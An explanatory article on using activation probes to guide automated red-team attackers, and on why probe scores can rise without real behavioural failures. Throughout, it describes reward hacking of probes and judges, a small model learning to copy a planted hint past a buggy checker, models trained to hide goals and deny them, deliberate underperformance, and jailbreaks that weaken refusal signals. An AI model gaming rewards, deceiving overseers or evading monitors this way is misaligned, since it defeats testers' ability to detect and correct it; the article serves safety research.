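# Red-team attackers that move an internal probe without causing real behavioural failures

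## What does it mean for a red-team attacker to game a probe?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before they cause harm. For language models, much of this work is automated. An attacker, which is a model or search procedure, writes inputs for the model being tested, called the target. A judge, which is a person or another model, reads each of the target's responses and decides whether a behavioural failure occurred. A behavioural failure is any output or action that the testers want to rule out, such as lying to the user or helping with a cyberattack.

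Some failures are so rare that the judge returns "no" almost every time, which gives the attacker nothing to learn from. Testers can then guide the attacker with a number read from the target's internal state. But the attacker may find inputs that raise this number without making the target misbehave.

Suppose an attacker's task is to make a chatbot lie to the user. The attacker pastes in a story about a car dealer who hides a cracked engine block from a buyer, then asks what was wrong with the car. The chatbot truthfully answers that the engine block was cracked. A deception detector inside the chatbot still gives a high reading, so the attacker gets credit for causing a lie even though the chatbot didn't tell one.

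In this example, the chatbot speaks in its own voice because asking it to play the dealer would make the case ambiguous. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is unclear whether a model in such a role is deceiving anyone or just following an instruction.

### The probe

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long vector of numbers, and these vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that reads a property from them. The usual kind is linear:

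score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h measures how far h lies along the direction of w. The sigmoid function σ converts the sum w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. Only movement along w changes the score, so any text that pushes h in that direction raises it, whatever the target then does.

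A probe has to reduce a conversation's many tokens to a single score. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w·h over all the tokens, then adds b, and fires when the score passes a chosen threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues also tried using the last token's score and the maximum over tokens, among other rules. All of these take very little extra compute, because the target computes its activations anyway.

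The weights come from labelled examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of texts that contain the same factual statement. One text has a system prompt instructing the model to pretend to be honest, and the other has one instructing it to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained on activations from incomplete statements such as "The blue whale is the...". They then used logistic regression to find the w and b that best separate the two sets of activations.

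A direction found with this recipe may respond to things other than deception. The standard version of the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which makes the car-dealer story more plausible. It also misfired when the researchers had the model play a Boeing spokesperson under orders to protect the company's reputation. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe marked the answer as deceptive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that one reason for such errors is that many probes track things that merely accompany truth in their training data, such as compliance with instructions.

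Even a direction that detects a behaviour well may have little to do with producing it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) scored texts with each direction to test detection, then added the direction to the model's activations to see whether the behaviour followed. For deception, the best directions for detection were not the best for steering.

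Testers can also take their score from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is called an SAE latent, and its strength on a given text can be used in the same way as a probe score. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the property, but a latent is described afterwards, based on the texts that activate it, so its description can be wrong. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent whose published description was misleading because the latent fired mostly on the number "1".

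### One turn of the loop

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, built a complete loop of this kind. The attacker is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, and the targets are Gemma 3 models, whose weights Google has published. Each audit looks for one behaviour, such as blackmail or sycophancy, and keeps four conversations alive at a time. One turn runs as follows:

1. For each live conversation, the attacker writes two candidate messages.
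2. The target, with its weights frozen, replies to all eight.
3. The software averages the target's activations at one layer over the tokens of the new message and the reply, and the probe turns that average into a score.
4. The four highest-scoring conversations survive, and the software drops the rest.

After twelve turns, the target has written 96 replies. A judge model then scores every exchange from 0 to 1, and the highest score is the result of the audit. The probe guides the search, but only the judge's scores determine whether the search succeeded.

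This probe is a regressor with no sigmoid, trained to predict the judge's score for the current turn plus its discounted scores for later turns. The training target at turn t is Vₜ = rₜ + 0.9·Vₜ₊₁, where rₜ is the judge's score at that turn. If the judge gives 0 now, 0 on the next turn and 1 on the turn after that, which is the last, the current target is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. A high probe score on a harmless exchange is therefore an error only if no failure follows later in the conversation.

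If two of the eight candidates in such a loop contain the car-dealer story, both score high, partly because the average in step 3 includes the attacker's own words, and both are kept. The attacker builds on them, the following turns bring in more swindlers, and the score stays high while the judge keeps recording honest answers. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. It can happen without any intent on the attacker's part, because selecting candidates by score is enough to produce it.

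### Four outcomes

Whether an input counts as a real find depends on how its probe score and failure rate compare with those of a baseline input. In the example, the baseline could be the same question after a story about an honest dealer. The failure rate is the share of the target's replies in which the judge finds a lie.

| | Failure more frequent | Failure no more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe score raised** | *Confirmed hit.* With a sales target to meet, the chatbot tells a buyer that the cracked engine is sound, and the probe fires. | *Probe-only hit.* The chatbot truthfully explains what the dealer in the story hid, and the probe fires. |
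| **Probe score not raised** | *Missed detection.* The chatbot tells the buyer the same lie in flat, routine wording, and the probe stays quiet. | *No find.* The chatbot answers honestly, and the probe stays quiet. |

Some inputs that raise a probe's score also cause real behavioural failures. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers on purpose whenever its input suggested that an audit was under way. They then trained a probe to recognise such inputs and searched for text that would raise the probe's score. The resulting inputs made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, the researchers had labelled examples of the trigger to train the probe on, which testers looking for an unknown failure would lack.

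The table refers to frequency because a chatbot's replies vary from one sample to the next. A single lie after a high score may be chance, so confirming a hit requires repeated samples from both the new input and the baseline.

If a probe fails to detect that the target is lying, an attacker that follows the probe's score abandons the conversation, and the testers never learn of the lie. Researchers call activations "obfuscated" when the probe scores them as harmless even though the unwanted behaviour occurs.

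The judge can be wrong too, and its mistakes put inputs in the wrong column. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services system, using a score based on the system's outputs. On review, the researchers found that some of the wins their judge model had credited did not break the policy under attack. They caution that a scoring error does not show that the attacker has learned to exploit it, and the same applies to probes. If one story about a liar sets off the probe, that is a false alarm, but the attacker is gaming the probe once selection or training makes such stories a growing part of what it writes.

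### Three uses of the score

How far an attacker can drift towards probe-only hits depends partly on what the score controls.

In Jao and Lampinen's loop, the probe only ranks candidate messages. The attacker proposes eight ordinary messages each turn and the probe's ranking determines which one is used, so the search is limited to messages the attacker would have written anyway. The conversation can still move far from its starting point over twelve turns, because each chosen message becomes context for the next.

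A token-by-token search has no such limit. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, the method that Graham and colleagues build on, uses gradients (the slopes of the score with respect to the input) to estimate which single-token replacement would raise the score most. It makes that replacement and repeats. To keep the text readable, it maximises f(t) − λ·H(t), where f(t) is the score of text t, H(t) measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and λ weights that penalty. With a small λ, the search could fill the question about the car with words like "swindle" and "forged" until the score peaks, and the chatbot might still answer it correctly. The method needs the target's weights, while ranking needs only its activations.

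Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. In Liu and colleagues' loop the attacker writes twelve attacks for each of four goals per round, and the reward for each attack enters the update relative to its group:

A = (r − μ) / (s + 0.1)

Here r is the reward for one attack, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same goal. Attacks with a positive A become more likely in later rounds, and those with a negative A become less likely. The formula works for any source of r. If r came from a deception probe, the update would favour stories about liars over plain questions whenever the stories scored higher. After the 50 rounds of a run, the attacker's weights would encode this preference, whereas a ranking search starts afresh with each audit.

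The closest published case of a probe rewarding a model that writes inputs comes from outside red-teaming. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write maths, coding and software-repair tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model, the solver. Running the solver on every task would have been too slow, so they used the score from a probe that predicted difficulty as the reward. For the final results they ran the solver and ignored the probe, much as Jao and Lampinen use a judge for the verdict.

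### Three situations that are easy to confuse

The attacker in the car-dealer example is looking for real lies. It has no instructions about the probe, and the target's weights stay fixed, so it can change the target's activations only by changing the text. If it finds text that triggers the probe without making the target lie, it does so by accident.

Other researchers ask the attacker to fool the probe. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, described a probe to several language models and asked them for conversations that it would misclassify, giving them feedback after every round. The probe, which follows McKenzie and colleagues' design, detects high-stakes conversations. One attacker found that it fires on a question about buying a $0.99 set of drawing brushes if the licence mentions statutory damages. For this attacker, a false alarm is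 a success. The experiment therefore measures how easily an attacker can find the probe's errors when it is trying to. An attacker looking for real failures might come across them far less often. The attackers also wrote both sides of each conversation and the target only read the text, so there was no target behaviour to check.

When developers use a probe while training the target model's weights, the danger is missed detections instead of false alarms, because training can reward the model for lies that keep the probe's score low. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a probe to choose which of a model's answers an expensive, reliable labeller should check. A cheap labeller, which they simulated as preferring lies that the probe had missed, rated the rest, and the model trained on the combined ratings.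 They kept the probe out of the reinforcement-learning reward because earlier work had found that models can learn to evade a monitor that penalises them directly.

A model trained on a probe's score cannot always directly alter the activations behind that score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model for correcting its own factual errors, but during training they read the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. Wolf and colleagues did the same with their task writer. In both cases, the model being trained could change its score only by writing different text. An attacker facing a frozen target has the same limitation.

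## Why guide an attacker by the target's activations instead of its outputs?

An attacker working against a frozen target needs to know which texts came closest to causing a failure. The judge's verdict works well for this when the target fails fairly often, but when failures are very rare, it doesn't distinguish texts that almost caused a failure from those that came nowhere near one.

### When every attempt fails

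In Liu and colleagues' training loop, the attacker writes twelve attacks per goal, and the update compares each reward with the group's mean. If all twelve attacks fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so the attacker's weights don't change, even if one of the attacks nearly succeeded.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, worked out how often such an attacker gets anything to learn from. If a single attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker writes K attacks per goal, the share of groups that contain both a success and a failure is

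1 − (1 − p)ᴷ − pᴷ

The other groups provide no training signal, because all their rewards are equal. With p = 0.001 and K = 8, only about 0.8% of groups are informative. Against two recent OpenAI models, p was even lower, and attackers trained directly against them with existing methods ended with a success rate of 0%. *Climbing the Hill* addresses this by training the attacker against weaker targets first and moving to a stronger one only when the attacker already succeeds against it occasionally.

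A search that doesn't change the attacker's weights has the same problem. If the judge gives all eight candidate messages a 0, the software has to choose at random which four to keep. If one in a thousand replies is a failure, an audit of 96 replies has only about a 9% chance of containing a failure.

Conversations add a further difficulty, since the message that mattered may come several turns before the failure. *There are Levels to It* (2025), an earlier attempt to plan attacks over whole dialogues, says few researchers use reinforcement learning for this, largely because rewards are sparse and underspecified. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it with rewards based only on outputs. Within a few thousand queries, its attackers learned to make targets retract correct answers (45% success on average), ignore preferences the user had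 stated earlier (19%) and produce harmful text (77%). Outputs alone can therefore be enough when failures are easy enough to find. In a test on one target, though, success per query fell as the attacker wrote more turns. Huang and colleagues suspect that more turns make it harder to work out which one earned the reward, and that an untrained attacker seldom tries an indirect approach.

### Finer signals from the outputs

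A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, including replies it almost never gives, and those probabilities differ between prompts that all fail. An attacker can use these differences to compare failed prompts, so getting the same verdict on every prompt is not alone a reason to read activations.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers with the reward log p(y | x), where x is the attacker's prompt and y is a reply that the testers chose in advance. If one prompt gives y a probability of 10⁻¹² and another gives it 10⁻⁹, the target will not produce y in either case, but the second prompt scores higher by ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the attacker can learn from the difference. For 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 25 prompts succeeded every time.

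The weak point is the choice of y. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues chose an agreeable opening of the form "Sure, here is a tutorial on...". A target can open that way and then write nothing harmful, so they added a judge's harmfulness rating to the reward to limit reward hacking. They still saw some hacking of the judge.

Many failures have no fixed wording. A chatbot can lie about an engine in thousands of ways, and testers can only describe what they are looking for. For such failures, Li and colleagues trained one model to write replies that fit the description and another to find prompts that produce those replies. They had first tried rewarding prompts by the probability that a verifier model would say the reply fitted. That reward is graded too, but the resulting attacker did no better than one that had only imitated examples. Both averaged −1.13 on the verifier's log score,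 compared with −0.70 for the two-stage version, so a graded score does not guarantee that an attacker will improve.

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by Schwettmann on work at the research lab Transluce, describes another way to search for a behaviour that is too rare to give a useful reward. The behaviour was a chatbot encouraging a distressed user to self-harm. Transluce's researchers sample replies from a separate model and use them to compute a lower bound on how likely the target is to show the behaviour. The simplest such bound is p(y | x), the probability that the target gives a particular reply y to the prompt x, where y is any reply that shows the behaviour. This probability rises smoothly long before anyone sees the target fail.

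*BLOOM-WILT* also doesn't use activations. It extends BLOOM, an auditing tool that invents scenarios, plays the user and rates the target's behaviour. BLOOM-WILT adds an auditor model that revises its strategy based on the scores of earlier conversations. It also mixes the target's next-token probabilities with those the target computes when a system prompt asks for the bad behaviour. With both changes, it scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of 32 pairings of target and behaviour. It raised the small model Qwen3.5-4B's average rating for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%.

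Revising the messages alone reached only 66%, so most of that gain came from changing how replies were sampled from the target. The unmodified target assigns the tokens in these replies as high an average probability as the tokens in its ordinary replies. But a tester who wants a failure rate would still have to sample the target normally and count the failures.

Another option is to search for categories of user query instead of single prompts. Anthropic describes a method that does this and that found rare violations of a model's intended character with far fewer queries than a full deployment would take.

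Attackers can also game output-based rewards. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports early experiments that used an automated detector's verdict on a single goal directly as the reward. The attacks were simpler and reward hacking was more common than in the final method, which trained the attacker on many goals. However, a high probe score can be further removed from the target's behaviour, because it requires no particular text from the target, while a high output-based reward requires the attacker to at least find a prompt that makes some particular text likely.

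### What activations could add

A target's activations may show how close it is to failing before it fails. Suppose a chatbot answers a car buyer honestly but would lie if the buyer mentioned a sales deadline. If some measure of its activations during the honest conversation varies with how close that conversation is to one where it would lie, a search could use that measure to find the deadline. The tester could then confirm the failure by reading the reply. This makes the task easier than working out what a model believes but does not say, because that can't be checked by reading a reply.

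The activations may not contain this information, and even if they do, a probe trained on known failures may not find it. A search strong enough to exploit it also creates a problem, because enough optimisation over the input can make almost any language model produce almost any text. Testers therefore learn little from the mere existence of a bad input. They want inputs that the target might plausibly receive, which limits how hard they can optimise.

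A probe takes little compute, and testers using one don't have to choose a reply in advance. Jao and Lampinen tested this idea on whole conversations.

### The audit as a sequence of decisions

They describe an audit as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices that follow one another. The state s is the scenario and the conversation so far. The action is the attacker's next message, and the target's reply, which is partly random, produces the next state. The reward r(s) is the judge's score for the behaviour, from 0 to 1. The probe's training target, the discounted sum of judge scores, then has to allow for several continuations of the same state:

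V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (mean or maximum of V over the continuations of s)

At the end of a conversation, V(s) is r(s). Taking the mean gives the value of a state if the attacker carries on as usual, and taking the maximum gives its value if the attacker always picks the best message it tried. Jao and Lampinen trained a separate probe for each version.

Suppose the judge scores three successive exchanges 0, 0 and 0.8. Working backwards from the last, their values are 0.8, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. If the attacker had also tried a different third message that the judge scored 0, the values in the maximum version would stay the same. In the mean version, the two branches would average 0.4, so the second exchange would drop to 0.36 and the first to 0.324.

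Jao and Lampinen chose the probe's weights to minimise the squared prediction error, and they chose which layer to read based on results from a separate set of conversations. They used a separate probe for each combination of behaviour and target.

V adds up scores from many turns, while the audit's result is the single highest judge score. A branch with five exchanges at 0.3 has a value of about 1.23 at its start. A branch that scores 0, then 1.0 (a full failure) on the next turn, and ends there has a value of 0.9. Even a probe that predicted V perfectly would score the first branch higher, although only the second contains a full failure.

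This method also needs failures. If the judge gives every training conversation a 0, the regression learns to predict 0 everywhere. Because a well-behaved target supplies few positive scores, Jao and Lampinen also tried using conversations from audits of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, with the judge's original scores. They ran these conversations through a larger target and trained a probe on its activations, using none of the larger target's own replies. Like the curriculum in *Climbing the Hill*, this approach depends on a weaker model that fails often enough to learn from.

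### What the probe gained

The main experiment covered 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, in three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). Every method ran ten audits per behaviour and size. The baseline was Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which the attacker decides when to continue a conversation and when to go back and try something else. Jao and Lampinen compared it with their own loop, which uses beam search to extend and prune several conversations at once. They stopped each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search.

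They ran the beam search with several ways of choosing which four candidates to keep. One method chose at random. Another used a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which read each candidate conversation three times and forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns, then ranked the candidates by median forecast. With eight candidates in each of twelve turns, this takes 3 × 8 × 12 = 288 extra judge calls per audit, which using the probe avoids. The table gives the highest judge score per audit, averaged over the 18 behaviours.

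| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe (mean version) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe (maximum version) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Each average has a 95% interval of about ±0.1, but every row covers the same behaviours, so comparing methods behaviour by behaviour is more precise. Probe-guided search beat Petri by 0.30 to 0.34 on the smallest target and by 0.22 to 0.24 on the other two.

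The switch to beam search accounts for between 60% and 80% of that improvement over Petri. With random choice in place of the probe, the same beam search beat Petri by 0.24 on the 4B model and by 0.15 on each of the others. A tester who can't read the target's activations could still get this part of the gain. The probe added another 0.06 to 0.10, and the intervals for that addition exclude zero for both probes at all three sizes.

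The probes stayed within 0.05 of the Opus judge on average. The two probe versions barely differed on the larger targets, perhaps because the mean and maximum of only two candidates are closely related.

On the 12B and 27B models, probes trained on conversations with the 4B model scored within about 0.01 of probes trained on the target's own conversations. Jao and Lampinen also tried the probes trained on the 4B conversations on Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation for which they had no conversations to train on. These probes scored 0.79, against 0.68 for random choice, and beat random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours.

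### How hard the search leaned on the probe

These results are good evidence that a linear probe can help steer an audit, but they come from favourable conditions. The behaviours were not very rare for these targets. Random choice reached average peaks above 0.7, so a search guided by outputs had plenty of signal to follow, and the Opus judge, which reads only text, guided the search about as well as the probe did. The benefit of reading activations here was fewer judge calls. The main reason to use activations is that a search guided by outputs may find nothing, and that case remains largely untested.

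The selection also put only mild pressure on the probe. Each turn, it could discard only four of eight messages, all written by an attacker that never saw a probe score. If eight scores come from one normal distribution, the best four lie on average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of a thousand lies 3.2 above it. The effect accumulates over twelve rounds, but a search over single tokens, as in ContextBench, or an attacker trained on the score for thousands of steps can reach much more extreme scores. The probe's errors can matter more at those extremes.

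Jao and Lampinen do not report, in the main text or the appendices, how often the probe ranked a conversation highly when it never produced the behaviour. The nearest figure is a concordance index above 0.8, which means that when an exchange the judge flagged is paired with one it did not, the probe gives the flagged one the higher score more than 80% of the time.

That figure is compatible with very different numbers of false leads. For example, suppose the probe scores of flagged and unflagged exchanges follow two normal curves of equal width, with an index of 0.8. A threshold reached by only 2.3% of unflagged exchanges would then be reached by about 21% of flagged ones. If the judge flags half of all exchanges, roughly 10% of those reaching the threshold are unflagged, but this rises to roughly 84% if it flags only 2%. Some of these unflagged exchanges would be early steps towards a later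 failure, which a value probe is supposed to pick out, and the rest would be wasted effort. So a probe that is a reliable guide to common failures can be a poor guide to rare ones, even if it separates flagged from unflagged exchanges equally well in both cases.

### A judge at both ends

The probe was trained to predict judge scores, and judge scores were also used to decide whether the search had succeeded, so a judging error common to training and evaluation would look like success.

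If the judge in the car-dealer story tends to give 0.6 to honest replies in conversations full of fraud, the probe would learn that such conversations are valuable, and the search would steer towards them. The judge would then give 0.6 again at the end, raising the audit's result even though the target never lied. One inflated score is enough, because the result is the maximum over every exchange in the audit. The judge is also told to score how strongly the replies "exhibit or move toward" the behaviour, so a middling score need not mean a failure. However, it is told to score what the target writes and to ignore what the attacker is trying to achieve.

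Jao and Lampinen discuss this risk in an appendix. The text given to the judge can include the name of the behaviour or the attacker's instructions, so a high score may mean only that the conversation is about, for example, blackmail. They list five checks to make before trusting a score. One is to remove these labels and judge the conversations again. Another is to remove the target's replies, after which the scores should drop to the minimum. They publish no figures from these checks.

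One result suggests that the probes' advantage is not purely circular. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the final scores in the main comparison, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave them for Gemma 4 31B, and the probes still beat random choice by 0.11. The advantage therefore does not depend on the quirks of one final judge. Two models from the same company may share blind spots, so human ratings of the highest-scoring exchanges would be a stronger test.

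The same appendix shows how easily a probe can learn the wrong feature. Before the value probes, Jao and Lampinen trained ordinary behaviour probes on pairs of conversations, one with the behaviour and one without, and compared four ways of producing the pairs. When a separate model wrote the contrasting reply, the probe scored 0.94 on test pairs made the same way, where 0.5 is chance, but averaged 0.51 on pairs made in the other ways. It had apparently learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart. A probe trained on replies under different system prompts fell from 0.94 to 0.43, probably because the replies differed in length. A probe trained on minimally edited replies scored only 0.66 on its own kind of pair but averaged 0.60 on the others. Training on an equal mix of all four kinds transferred best, at 0.72. A tester who chose a probe by its accuracy on familiar test data would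 therefore probably have given the attacker a detector of style or length instead of the behaviour.

### When checking the output is enough

Sometimes a short program can check whether the failure occurred, and then a probe may add nothing. A small experiment with the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how this can happen. Unlike in red-teaming, the experimenter was training the model's own weights and used the probe only to watch for reward hacking.

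The program that checked the model's arithmetic answers had a deliberate bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never produced this wrong number, so training had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then made the sums harder and put the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, along with an example of someone copying it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time.

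A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on the same scale. But one line of code comparing the answer with the hint identified every copied answer. The experimenter then changed the checker to require written working, hoping the model would disguise its copying in a way that only a probe would catch. Instead, the model did the sums honestly, and disguised copying never became established.

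The probe's score at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, matters more for an attacker. It was only 0.565, close to chance. An attacker needs a signal that differs between prompts that have not yet caused a failure, but this probe could recognise a failure only after the model had written it.

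## Why can a probe score rise while the behaviour stays the same?

A probe's score depends on one weighted sum of the target's activations. The later layers do much more with those activations to produce the reply, so the score can rise without the target behaving differently. For example, suppose the activation vector is (h₁, h₂), and the target lies to the car buyer whenever h₁ exceeds 2. The number h₂ measures how much the conversation is about swindling and has no effect on whether the target lies.

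If the lies in the training data cluster near (3, 3) and the honest replies near (0, 0), the boundary halfway between the two groups is the line h₁ + h₂ = 3. A probe that fires when the sum exceeds 3 classifies every training example correctly. But it also fires at (0, 4), where the target is honest, and does not fire at (2.5, 0), where the target lies. One unit of h₂ raises the score as much as one unit of h₁, so an attacker optimising the score tends to raise whichever is easier to change through the text. Here that is h₂, because a story about a crooked dealer is easier to write than a message that makes an honest chatbot lie.

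Something like h₂ can enter a real probe's score in four ways. The probe may have learned a surface cue from its training data, or it may detect a topic instead of a tendency to act. The direction it reads may have little effect on the model's output. Or the search may reach inputs unlike the probe's training data. These causes overlap, and a single probe-only hit can involve several.

### A surface cue in the training data

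Harmful requests in public datasets tend to share phrasings and words, so a probe can score well on familiar data by detecting those. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, depending on the dataset and the model. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share fell to between 0% and 17% on the two datasets they tested.

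Single words also affected the probes' scores. The probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

XSTest pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, so training on it should make this shortcut less useful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models, mainly to test whether a probe still works after a developer trains the model further. The probes used the average activation over the last eight tokens of the prompt. On XSTest prompt types held out from training, they had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73.

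Tsatsos then tried the same probes on prompts from other sources. They flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Their AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. An attacker that started from ordinary instructions could therefore trigger the probe far more often just by making its requests sound dangerous. Tsatsos did not measure replies, so it is unknown how the models would have behaved on the prompts the probes wrongly flagged.

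Surface cues may not explain every failure of this kind. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 AUC points on datasets they were not trained on. Fomin looked for SAE latents that merely identified the dataset and found that these shortcuts did not causally account for the loss.

The misleading cue can also be the answer a task requires, rather than wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on ally conversations to detect the truth gets the same labels as one trained to detect the required answer.

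When a model lies to a rival, what it says is the opposite of the truth. On a Gemma 2 model trained until it lied to every rival, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival conversations, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. In a test on a Llama model, accuracy on held-out ally conversations could not distinguish two probes, because both classified every conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

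### A topic instead of a tendency to act

A target model can represent a request as harmful and still refuse it. If an attacker tries to elicit harmful replies by maximising a harmfulness probe's score, it can score highly just by making very harmful requests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. A harmfulness probe can therefore give the same high score to a request that the target refuses and to one that gets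 through, so the attacker can't rely on the score to learn which attacks worked.

To separate the two directions' causal effects, the researchers added a question to each request about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is stronger evidence because a refusal signal might also favour the word "No". *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions, but this changes the target model's weights.

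Deception probes raise a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues, whose training pairs differ only in the instruction, concluded that their probes detect intent rather than particular content. But the labels record what the model was told to do, and a model doesn't always do as it is told. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "instructed to deceive" agrees with the label "lied", when both instructions are equally common:

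agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of replies that are lies under each instruction. If a model lies in 5% of replies under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the instruction correctly indicates whether a reply is a lie in only 77.5% of cases. A probe that detected the instruction perfectly would therefore be wrong about lying in 22.5% of cases.

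In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on such instructions did not rank actual lies consistently. Only two of the five tests had enough examples of both obeying and disobeying, and their AUCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the bit, so neither instruction produced a lie, but the probes still separated the instructions. These are small tests in an artificial game, but they show how an instruction to deceive could raise a probe's score even if the target ignores it.

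Some probes detect more than the topic. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested models that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. Because the researchers had chosen the goals, they knew which denials were false. In one comparison, probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 99.7%, and caught 94% of the false ones at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Both kinds of denial are about hidden goals, so the topic alone can't explain the result. The exception was a model built to underperform at maths, for which the AUC was 63%.

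### A direction with little effect on the output

Bajwa and Poesio's tests on deception showed that the best direction for detecting a behaviour need not be the best for producing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that readable information may be "epiphenomenal", meaning it is present in the activations but does not affect the output.

The mathematics of linear classifiers gives one reason to expect a difference. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as lies and honest replies, and let Σ describe how activations vary within each group. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same Σ, the direction that separates them best is

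w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Suppose lies and honest replies differ by one unit on average in h₁ and not at all in another number, h₃. Both have a variance of 1, and they share background noise that gives them a correlation of 0.8. The best probe for this training data is then proportional to h₁ − 0.8·h₃, because subtracting part of h₃ cancels some of the noise in h₁. An attacker who finds text that lowers h₃ by one unit and leaves h₁ unchanged raises the score by 0.8, even though h₃ alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest replies. The attack doesn't need a surface cue, because it exploits the same subtraction that makes the probe accurate.

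Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ in three models, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for the noise, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ itself. They measured how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly adding it to the activations (steering) changed the model's behaviour, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). The best direction for detection therefore changed behaviour less than some nearby directions did, though it may still have been effective.

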